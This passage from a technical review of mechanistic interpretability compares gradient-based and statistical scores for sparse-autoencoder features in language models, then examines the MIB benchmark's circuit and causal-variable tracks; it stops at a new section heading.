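A feature can rank high on a statistical importance test but have little effect on the model's output. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. One such test had ranked one feature first for this task and another 23rd. Ablating the top-ranked feature moved the activations four times as far as ablating the 23rd, but it raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues selected this example with a rule that favoured such cases, so it does not show how common they are.

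They also used each of several scores to choose up to ten features per task on some of the prompts, then ablated each set of features together on the remaining prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by gradient changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope. The gradient sets also had a larger effect than the sets chosen by class-mean difference in 24 of the 28. Some of this advantage is built in, because the gradient rule picked the set with the largest predicted total effect, and the test measured total effect. A large effect on one answer also doesn't show that the features are specific to the task.

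### Where the gradient stops working

The gradient predicts steering effects less accurately as steering gets stronger. Guo and colleagues repeated the steering test on features that the statistical importance test had selected, scaling each step to the feature's highest activation on the test prompts. With a step equal to that activation, the gradient had the right sign for about 95 to 98% of features, but its prediction was off by more than half for 4 to 24%, depending on the model. With a step five times as large, the prediction was off by more than half for 65 to 74%.

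The model's top-ranked first answer token changed in 5 to 22% of cases at the smaller step and in 30 to 68% at the larger one. People usually steer a model to change what it writes, so the gradient is least reliable at the strengths they are most likely to use. The gradient picked the most responsive feature in all 28 combinations of model and task at a step of one standard deviation, but in only 16 at one maximum activation and 5 at five maximum activations. Random choice would succeed in about 3 of the 28.

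These figures may understate the error for someone who steers in only one direction. The measured effect was half the difference between steering forwards and backwards, which cancels the second-order term.

### Patching, zero ablation and mean ablation

A gradient score can also fail to predict an intervention's effect because it estimates the effect of a different intervention. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared attribution patching with exact activation patching on 1,000 random features from an SAE in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The rank correlation was 0.838 overall and above 0.95 among the 5% of features with the highest scores. Attribution patching's correlation with zero ablation was only 0.36, and its correlation with mean ablation was 0.19, too low to rule out there being no relationship.

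Mismatched baselines, which caused similar failures in Dhawan's fly network, don't fully explain this result. Sarkar and Deka's score uses a baseline of zero, so zero ablation should have matched it well.

The two low correlations are also imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.01 for the correlation of 0.36 would correspond to a sample of about 50 features. With a sample that small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. The safest reading is that agreement with patching doesn't guarantee agreement with ablation.

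### Counting the features that matter

The main question for Sarkar and Deka was how many directions in a layer affect the output at all. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that gives the response of every logit to every coordinate of the residual stream on input $x$. Averaging $J^\top J$ over inputs gives a matrix whose eigenvalues measure how strongly the output responds along each of its main directions. If $p_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, the causal dimensionality is

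$$\kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If the output responds equally to $k$ directions and to no others, $\kappa$ equals $k$. If it responds to two directions and one accounts for 90% of the total, $\kappa$ is about 1.4. Computing $\kappa$ exactly would take thousands of backward passes per input, so they counted SAE features with high attribution scores instead.

They compared seven SAEs for the same layer, and the widest had 64 times as many features as the narrowest. From the narrowest to the widest, the number of features that fired at least occasionally grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number above a fixed attribution threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. They conclude that most of the features a wider SAE adds describe the activations without affecting the output.

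The starting count of 328 follows from the threshold, which was set so that 2% of the narrowest SAE's 16,384 features would pass. The same rule gave 328 for the larger model Gemma-2-9B, so the match is not evidence about whether model size matters. Only the counts for the wider SAEs are informative, and these fell to 171 before rising.

The growth rate also depends on the threshold. At a threshold ten times lower, the number of features above it grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number that fired. The result failed a robustness criterion that Sarkar and Deka had set in advance, although at stricter thresholds the number grew only 3.1- to 4.4-fold. In another series of SAEs, where the number of active features per token could rise with width, the count rose from 328 to 28,801. They treat that series as confounded, and the 4.35-fold figure comes from SAEs with matched sparsity.

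A curve fitted to the last four or so widths gives $\kappa \approx 1{,}990$, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130. The layer has only 2,304 dimensions, so the interval includes values that $\kappa$ can't take. A count of features is also a poor estimate of the number of directions, because several features can point in almost the same direction.

The same study shows why features from different layers are hard to compare. The score a feature needed to be in the top 2% of its layer fell 20-fold, from 0.000227 in layer 1 to 0.0000113 in layer 23. A single ranking of features from all layers would therefore put mostly early features at the top. That ranking could be correct if early features really have larger effects, but the study compared its estimates with exact patching only in layer 12, so it can't show whether the estimates' error also changes with depth.

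### Scores that explain a classifier

Another approach trains a classifier on SAE features and asks which features its predictions depend on. SHAP, a common method for explaining classifiers, divides a prediction among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input joins the others, over every order in which they could join. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$ and average feature activations $\bar f_i$, this reduces to

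$$\phi_i = w_i\,(f_i - \bar f_i).$$

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to recognise positive film reviews from SAE features in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. It scored 116 features, steered along each, and measured the change in GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these changes.

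| Classifier and score | Size of effect | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear, probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP weakly predicted the size of a feature's effect but not its direction, while the probe weight predicted the direction but not the size. SHAP probably loses the sign because the term $f_i - \bar f_i$ in its formula averages close to zero over many reviews for every feature, so the sign that remains is mostly chance. The weight $w_i$ keeps its sign because it doesn't depend on the review.

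SHAP scores for single reviews avoid this averaging. Among active features, they predicted the signed effects of ablation better than the averaged scores did, but the correlations were only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed much better with each other, at 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network. All three explain the same classifier, and GPT-2 may not use the features that the classifier uses, so their agreement is weak evidence about GPT-2. The two gradient methods here use gradients of the classifier's output, whereas Guo and colleagues got good results with gradients of the language model's output.

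Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment at known places. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the feature scores distinguished features whose activation had changed from other features with a performance of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. When they deleted a sentiment word, performance fell to 0.52. A deleted word's features are usually inactive in the edited sentence, so scores computed on that sentence mostly miss them.

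Activation statistics can still find groups of features that matter. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected features in Gemma-2-2B based only on whether they were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts. The four tasks were copying from the prompt, labelling word lists, completing invented rules and translating words. They then ablated each task's features together, using only prompts the model normally got right.

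Ablating the features that were active on nearly every prompt reduced accuracy in all twelve combinations of task and SAE design, and reduced it more than ablating equally large control groups of similarly active features. In one case, ablating nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating the control groups left it at 94% on average. In the weakest case, accuracy fell only to 96%, compared with 98% for the controls. Selecting features that were active on nearly every prompt was a useful way to find a causally important group, but it gave no estimate of each feature's individual effect.

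### Reading a feature's role from its direction

Researchers sometimes identify a feature by comparing its direction with a known one, such as the embedding of a word. This requires no gradients or labelled texts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested the method in a toy network that compresses 32 variables into 8 numbers and then reconstructs them. The trained network represented 22 of the variables well, so the correct directions were known.

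Bal trained SAEs on the 8 numbers and matched each variable to the SAE feature whose direction was closest, ignoring sign. Bal then switched on one variable at a time and ablated its matched feature. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when their variable was present, so ablating them did nothing. According to the paper's abstract, these 17 had passed the usual test for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but according to its results section, only one of them had.

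In a repeat run, 3 of the 18 features that passed the test in the degraded SAE never became active for their variable. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that passed never became active, and both had cosine similarities above 0.999. Good alignment was usually informative, but even a near-perfect match didn't guarantee that the feature would respond.

The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy network had stored some pairs of variables in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned only one feature for each line. SAE activations can't be negative, so the feature became active for one variable in the pair and never for the other. Ablating the feature had no effect on the second variable, but pushing the activations backwards along the feature's direction raised that variable, in one case by 310 times the average change in the others.

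When a feature's activation is zero, ablating it has no effect, but steering with it can still have a large one. In these cases the attribution score is also zero, but the gradient along the feature's direction is not, so the gradient alone would be the right guide to steering. There is little evidence from real models. Bal tried 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only 7 passed a looser test of alignment, and for one of those 7, the feature was never active for its concept.

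In a much larger study, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million features in six language models, using SAEs from three families. For the causal tests, they picked features that represent a single token, choosing those whose direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other token's. They ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit.

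In 178 of 208 layers, these features lowered their token's logit significantly more than control features with similar activation strength did. Of the other 30 layers, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B. The difference could partly result from how Cho and colleagues selected the features, since a direction close to a token's embedding may act on that token's logit directly. They therefore repeated the test in nine settings with controls equally close to an embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight.

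The direction predicted the sign of the effect much better than its size. Ablating features for numbers lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, but ablating features for ordinary nouns, about half of the total, lowered it by only 0.06. That reduces the word's odds by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. The size also depended on depth: with one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop rose from 0.02 in the first quarter of layers to 0.26 in the last. But early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disturbance in later layers, so a test that measures only the token's final logit would underestimate the effects of early features.

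### Effects that change from prompt to prompt

A score averaged over prompts assumes that the feature does roughly the same thing on each of them. Hoang and colleagues tested this by ablating a feature on many prompts and recording how every logit in the vocabulary changed. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes on prompt $i$, the average agreement between pairs of prompts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_k}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_k\|}.$$

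If $C$ is 1, ablation always shifts the logits in the same direction. A feature that helps the model copy a word might raise the logit for "enlarged" on one prompt and for "find" on another. Ablating it would then change two almost unrelated sets of logits, so $C$ would be near 0 even if both effects were large.

In all three SAE designs, Hoang and colleagues found that the effects of most features they studied did not line up along one direction. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had more regular effects, although these usually spread over several directions. The effects of features linked to copying and rule-following were mostly scattered. Some of this difference may come from how the features were selected, since the studyused a trained mask to choose the recall features and frequency of activation to choose the copying and rule-following features.

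Later layers turn the same shift along a feature's direction into different logit changes depending on the rest of the context. A gradient score, unlike a label such as "raises the logit of France", can account for this because researchers compute it separately for each prompt and correct answer. A feature's average effect on one pair of words, such as "wonderful" and "awful", is also weak evidence of its effect on other words.

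### Whether the dictionary can be trusted

All of these scores depend on the SAE that defines the features, and a second SAE for the same layer may define different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values shared about 30% of their features. An important feature in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart to test in another.

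The SAE family may also matter. Cho and colleagues compared LlamaScope SAEs, made for Llama models, with the GemmaScope and BatchTopK SAEs available for Gemma models. After ablating each feature, they used the logit lens to read the token's rank at the same layer. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98% of LlamaScope features, but for only 62 to 71% of features in most of the SAEs on Gemma models. They conclude that LlamaScope features are more redundant, meaning that other features compensate when one is ablated.

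That comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE from that of the model, because it used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other two SAE families only on Gemma models. Comparisons within one model are stronger evidence. For 627 matched tokens in two Gemma models, ablating the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more than ablating the GemmaScope feature. These two families use different activation functions, but a controlled comparison of similar functions found a small difference in the opposite direction. The activation function alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. The remaining possible explanations are the training data, the dictionary's width and other parts of the training recipe.

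In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. An automated method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A feature can therefore be interpretable even if the model learned nothing corresponding to it. The activations of an untrained network can preserve regularities in the text itself, such as which token is present.

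The usual argument is that interventions are a stricter test than interpretability. An untrained transformer can't answer questions about capitals, so no ablation can destroy that ability. But an attribution score alone is not a stricter test. When Sarkar and Deka replaced their SAE's learned directions with random ones, 225 features still passed the threshold, compared with 328 before. When they instead made the encoder random, 3,040 passed, because almost every feature became active. Hoang and colleagues also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that SAEs with frozen random parts edited a model's behaviour about as well as fully trained ones.

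The ablation studies take their control features from the same SAE dictionary as the chosen features. They therefore show that the chosen features matter more than other features in that SAE, but not that the SAE's directions are better than random ones. To test that, a researcher would have to repeat the selection and the ablation with a random dictionary.

The doubt applies more to what a feature is than to the effect of changing it. If removing a direction from the activations changes the model's answer, that effect is a fact about the model, however the researcher found the direction. The difference between gradients and probes also seems to hold across dictionaries. When Guo and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on three of their models, using a second SAE of a different width, the probe slopes were again at least about 100 times as large as the gradient.

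The best-supported score for ablating one feature, or steering gently along it, is the gradient of the language model's own output, computed for the same replacement value as the planned intervention. For strong steering, or for changing several features together, it is safer to shortlist features by gradient and then run the intervention on them. This is often feasible because few features are active at once. The SAE that Guo and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B has about 41 active features per token.

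## The shared benchmark for circuits and causal variables

Each study in the last two sections chose its own models, tasks and ablations, so a correlation of 0.9 in one can't be compared with 0.6 in another. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardizes these choices. It has two tracks. The circuit track compares methods for finding the parts and connections that a task depends on. The causal variable track compares ways of splitting up a single hidden vector to find where it holds a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

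### Tasks, models and paired prompts

The four main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Both tracks use the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. One asks about the colour of an object and states the answer in the prompt. The other comes from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions split into easy and hard parts. The variable track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent or language of a city. The benchmark tests a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

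Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, so every method is tested with the same replacement values. Researchers upload their results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on private test prompts. The private set for Mary-and-John has 1,000 prompts, with names and objects that don't occur in the public data. The set for the colour questions has only 50, so small score differences on that task are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

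### Two scores from one curve

The circuit track judges a ranking of parts by building circuits of many sizes from it. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that keeps the top-ranked share $k$ of the model's connections, with everything else set to its counterfactual value, and let $f(C_k)$ be its faithfulness. The benchmark's two scores are areas on the graph of $f$ against $k$:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

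CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Suppose the circuits with up to half of the connections have a faithfulness of 1.4 and the larger ones 0.8. CPR is then 1.1, higher than the 1 that circuits matching the full model at every size would score, while CMD is 0.3, because neither group of circuits matches the full model.

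A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. This happens when the circuit leaves out parts that reduce the model's support for that answer, such as the heads that suppress a name the model is about to predict. CPR rewards leaving these parts out, while CMD penalises it, so CMD is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how the model works, including which parts suppress the right answer.

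A method can do well on both scores only by supplying different circuits for each. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs reached a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single series of circuits could produce both results, because faithfulness that averages 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1. The circuits for CPR probably come from ranking connections by signed score, which keeps only those that help the right answer, and the circuits for CMD from ranking them by absolute score.

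CPR also depends little on small circuits. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the benchmark tests circuit sizes spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and so on) but measures the area on a linear one. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections therefore contribute about 1% of the area, while those with 20% to 100% contribute four-fifths. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

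### Connections against whole nodes

Mueller and colleagues found that scoring connections (edges) worked better than scoring whole heads and MLP blocks (nodes), and that integrated gradients generally worked better than a single gradient. The table shows averages over the five task sets for Llama-3.1. Arora and colleagues list the CMD averages. The CPR averages are calculated from the task scores in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark.

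| Score | Unit | CMD (0 is best) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | Edges | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Attribution patching, mean | Edges | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | Edges | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | Edges | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| RelP | Edges | 0.08 | – |
| Information flow routes | Edges | 0.59 | – |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | Nodes | 0.45 | 0.55 |
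| Integrated gradients | Nodes | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Random order | Edges | 0.74 | about 0.25 |

Integrated gradients clearly outperforms plain attribution patching on CPR but barely on CMD. Over all eleven combinations of model and task set, the input version averages a CPR of 1.56, against 0.93 for plain attribution patching, while their average CMDs are 0.07 and 0.08. The extra runs therefore add very little here for someone who wants circuits that match the model. On Llama-3.1, RelP's average CMD only ties with that of plain attribution patching, although Arora and colleagues, who used that model for their comparison, describe RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark.

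Information flow routes, which use only the sizes of vectors and not the model's output, did much worse. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3.1, they had a CMD of 0.83, which was worse than the random ranking's 0.74.

Node scores did poorly partly because the benchmark measures circuit size in edges and counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small can have edges to 145 later parts, including the output, or about 1.2% of all edges in the model. Such a head is too large for any of the four smallest circuits, even if only two of its connections matter, while an edge method can include just those two. Edges with opposite effects can also cancel out in a node's score.

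One exception to this pattern is the colour questions, where node-level attribution patching earned a CPR of 1.69 and the best edge method in the table reached 1.05. On the other four Llama task sets, node-level attribution patching scored 0.26 or 0.27, no better than chance. With 50 test prompts, the colour result is weak evidence for nodes, but it raises the method's average to 0.55, which isn't close to any of its five scores.

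Counterfactual replacement did better than mean replacement for edges, partly because the benchmark evaluates every circuit with counterfactual ablation. A score does best when its baseline matches the ablation used in the test, as was also true in Dhawan's fly network.

### A model with a known circuit

Faithfulness measures whether the edges a method kept are enough, not whether they are the right ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore included a fifth model, from the InterpBench collection, which they trained to contain a known circuit. For this model, they measure how well a ranking separates the true edges from the others. The score is 1 if every true edge ranks above every other edge, and should be about 0.5 for a random order.

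| Method for scoring edges | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 |
| Random order | 0.44 |

The ranking differs from the one on the natural models. Integrated gradients over inputs, the strongest baseline on CPR, comes last among the gradient methods, and the mean baseline scores slightly higher than the counterfactual one once the test no longer involves a counterfactual ablation. These gaps are small, however. The random order scored 0.06 away from its expected value, so differences of that size on a single model are weak evidence.

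### Learned masks

Another way to rank parts is to train the ranking. A learned mask gives each part a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and runs the model with a blend of the part's normal value and its counterfactual value:

$$a_{\text{blend}} = \alpha\,a + (1 - \alpha)\,a'.$$

Gradient descent adjusts only the mask and leaves the model's weights fixed. It trains the mask to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes most of the $\alpha$ values to 0. Because all the parts change together, training responds to interactions that scoring parts one at a time misses. But it can leave out backup parts, as can any search for faithfulness alone.

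Learning a mask takes more computation and tuning than using gradients. A mask trained with one penalty gives a circuit of roughly one size, so measuring the whole faithfulness curve requires training many masks. Mueller and colleagues nonetheless report that UGS, a mask-learning method, did well on the circuit track.

*Matryoshka Attribution* gets a full ranking from a single training run. At every step it draws a random circuit size $k$ and sets the masks to

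$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k),$$

where $s_i$ is the learned score of part $i$ and $c_k$ is a constant chosen so that the masks add up to $k$. Raising $k$ raises every mask value, so the smaller circuits sit inside the larger ones, like the dolls in the method's name. No separate penalty is needed. Arora, Acharya and colleagues also prove that, in expectation, one step of plain gradient descent gives the scores of a form of integrated gradients. The method's gain over that baseline has to come from the later steps, in which the scores adapt to one another.

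### The shared task and the leaderboard

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods. They averaged the edge scores from three gradient methods and also used one set of gradient scores as the starting point for training a mask. Averaging all four results worked best. On Mary-and-John in GPT-2, this combination reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact edge patching and 1.85 for the best single gradient method. On the colour questions in Qwen-2.5, it reached 1.19, compared with 1.16.

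Nikankin and colleagues changed how the circuit is built from the scores. They resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. They also chose edges by solving an optimisation problem instead of using the usual greedy method. On Mary-and-John, their CMD matched or beat the best listed baseline on three of the four models and was 0.01 worse on Gemma-2. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, their CMD was worse, at 0.45 against 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

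Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on Mary-and-John in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, not far from the 0.72 of a random ranking. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall and that the best choice depends on the metric. Each entry covered only some of the models and tasks, and nobody compared running times.

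By September 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution* ranked first on the circuit leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

That lead is large, but the score is CPR, and the method trains its ranking to make the logit difference as large as possible. An average of 5.6 means that its circuits typically produce a logit difference in favor of the right answer several times larger than the full model's. The method is very good at finding the parts that help and dropping the parts that hinder. Testing whether it describes the model's own mechanism better than attribution patching would require CMD or a model with a known circuit.

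Arora, Acharya and colleagues criticise the metric themselves because the logit difference has no upper limit, so a very high faithfulness at one circuit size can hide a poor one at another. They propose an alternative called compactness, which measures how often the circuit still scores the right answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Overshooting doesn't improve a circuit's compactness, and small circuits count for more. But compactness doesn't register shifts too small to change which answer scores higher.

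### Swapping one variable

The causal variable track starts from a proposed algorithm for the task, written as a small program with named variables. For two-digit addition, one variable might be whether the ones column carries. Researchers then test whether some part of a hidden vector plays that variable's role.

The test is an interchange intervention. For the original problem "13 + 25", which has no carry, the counterfactual could be "17 + 28", which has one.

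1. Run the program on 13 + 25, but set its carry variable to the value from 17 + 28. The ones digit is still 8, and the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the program's answer is 48.
2. Run the language model on 13 + 25, but replace the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds the carry with its value from the run on 17 + 28.
3. Count a success if the model also answers 48.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of successes. The test is demanding because 48 is the right answer to neither problem. The model still outputs 38 if the replaced part holds too little information, and may output 45, the sum from the other prompt, if it holds too much. Replacing the entire vector often fails for the second reason.

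Distributed alignment search (DAS), mentioned earlier as a way to train a single direction, is the leading method for choosing what to replace. It multiplies the hidden vector by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the axes without losing information, swaps a fixed number of the new coordinates and rotates back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\big[(1 - m) \odot R h + m \odot R h_{\text{cf}}\big].$$

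Here $h_{\text{cf}}$ is the vector from the counterfactual run, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $m$ is 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts $R$ until the model's answers match the program's.

The mask methods instead keep the axes fixed and learn $m$, which selects coordinates from a given list. The list can be the vector's raw dimensions, its principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them) or the activations of an SAE's features. Both DAS and the masks learn from examples of the variable, but DAS can build new directions for it, while a mask over SAE features can only select from directions trained earlier for a different purpose.

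### SAE features against raw dimensions

The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What is swapped | Continent, Llama-3.1 | Position of right option, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 75 (83) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected raw dimensions | 68 (80) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
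| Selected principal components | 62 (74) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Selected SAE features | 64 (72) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole vector | 53 (62) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS generally performs best and that SAE features are no better than raw dimensions as a unit of analysis. Twelve comparisons across RAVEL, arithmetic and the colour questions support the second conclusion. Averaged over layers, selected SAE features scored below selected raw dimensions in all twelve, by about five points on average. In the best layer, SAE features were ahead in three of the twelve, each time by one point. One of these is the continent variable in Gemma-2 (72 against 71), which Mueller and colleagues name as the exception to their conclusion, though a one-point margin is weak evidence for an exception.

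This counts against SAEs more than it may seem, because the raw dimensions of the residual stream are arbitrary axes. If the model's variables matched SAE features closely, selecting the right few features should have worked better than selecting raw dimensions. But the result also depends on the particular SAEs and the selection method. The colour task has only 110 training examples, and a mask over a large dictionary covers many more candidates than a mask over raw dimensions, so some of the lost accuracy could come from picking the wrong features.

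Arithmetic is an exception to the general ranking. In Llama-3.1, DAS finds the carry best, and SAE features do much worse than raw dimensions. In Gemma-2, all three masks beat DAS, and the best DAS layer does no better than swapping the whole vector.

DAS could have reproduced any selection of raw dimensions of the same size, because leaving the axes where they are is a valid choice of $R$. It failed either because training got stuck or because the number of swapped coordinates, which the researcher fixes in advance for DAS but a mask can learn, was a bad fit. A low accuracy from a trained method therefore doesn't prove that the variable is absent. No method got above 44% in Gemma-2, so the model may also compute the carry in a way that the proposed program doesn't capture.

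Averages over layers have a similar problem, because a variable that the model holds in only a few layers will have a low average score even if a method isolates it perfectly there. The score at the best layer is better evidence than the average for a claim that the model represents the variable somewhere.

### Flexible maps and what they can find

Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team in the competition's variable track, added nonlinear functions to DAS. One version passes the rotated coordinates through a small neural network, and a simpler version passes them through a single S-shaped function. On Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. The small network did almost exactly as well. For the carry in arithmetic, the simpler version did not improve on plain DAS (53%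 against 54%).

Higher accuracy normally means that a method has isolated the variable better, but this does not hold if the map from hidden vector to variable can be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some such map makes the two match perfectly.

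The main assumptions are that each layer's state still identifies the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that leads to it. The map can then effectively identify the input from a layer's state, compute the algorithm's variable for that input and store the result in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the inverse map produces a state that makes the network give the required output. The network only has to turn this state into an output, because the map supplies the variable's values.

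The proof shows that such a map exists but not that it can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps for Pythia models. They used a two-step algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, with one variable that records the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, the accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

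The accuracy of linear maps, the kind that DAS uses, tracked the model's own performance more closely. It rose roughly in step with that performance during training and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This makes the linear restriction look sensible, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify it formally, and even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself was on the task. A linear map will miss anything the model stores nonlinearly, but a map flexible enough to find it may also find things the model doesn't store.

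The flexible maps had low accuracy on test prompts that shared no names with the training prompts, because they had learned about particular names rather than the order in which names appear. In another experiment, even the nonlinear maps stayed at about 50% accuracy for one algorithm, probably because they were too small. The existence of a suitable map in principle therefore doesn't guarantee success in practice, and performance on new kinds of input is useful evidence about what a map has learned.

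The objection applies only partly to the gains in the competition. The small network did no better than the single S-shaped function, so extra flexibility doesn't seem to be the source of the improvement. According to Arad and colleagues, the network was active only during training. If the final swap used an ordinary rotation, the theorem about arbitrary maps doesn't apply to it, and the nonlinearity may have helped training find better directions. The method improved results for cities but not for the carry, which is also consistent with a method that has limits.

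Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls before anyone treats the learned features as the model's own. One possible control is to train the same map on a model with random weights, where high accuracy would have to come from the map itself. Another is to test on names or cities that never occurred in training. The benchmark's private Mary-and-John prompts already do this for names, but the team submitted nothing for that task.

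### Two tracks, two questions

MIB does not directly compare layer scores with SAE features. The circuit track tests how well methods find the heads, blocks and connections that are enough to preserve a behaviour, and its standard entries score neither whole layers nor SAE features. The variable track tests how well methods find the part of a given hidden vector that holds a particular variable. A method can do best on this track without showing whether the vector's layer matters more than any other.

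The closest comparison between component-level and feature-level methods is between swapping the whole vector and swapping selected SAE features in the same layer. Averaged over layers, the SAE features did as well or better in all twelve comparisons. In the best layer, the whole vector did better in five of them, including the answer variable on the colour questions in Gemma-2, where it scored 100% and the SAE features scored 90%. These figures measure how well a swap changes one variable without disturbing others. Swapping the whole vector works well when the variable is the answer, because there is little else to disturb, but it disturbs other information when the variable is a city's continent. The figures don't show how well a layer's importance score or a feature's score would predict the effect of an ablation.

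Both tracks also test only whether a method can locate a circuit or causal variable. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks test whether a method can find a circuit but rarely whether anyone can explain what its components do. It builds a benchmark for these explanations on top of InterpBench.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues have extended the circuit track in a way that is more relevant to choosing a unit. Their version, MIB+, adds MLP neurons and SAE features in Llama-3.1, scored separately at each token, and gives the SAE's error term its own score. It also adds eight tasks, including four on subject–verb agreement, which earlier researchers had used to compare circuits of features with circuits of neurons.

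## Feature circuits compared with neuron circuits

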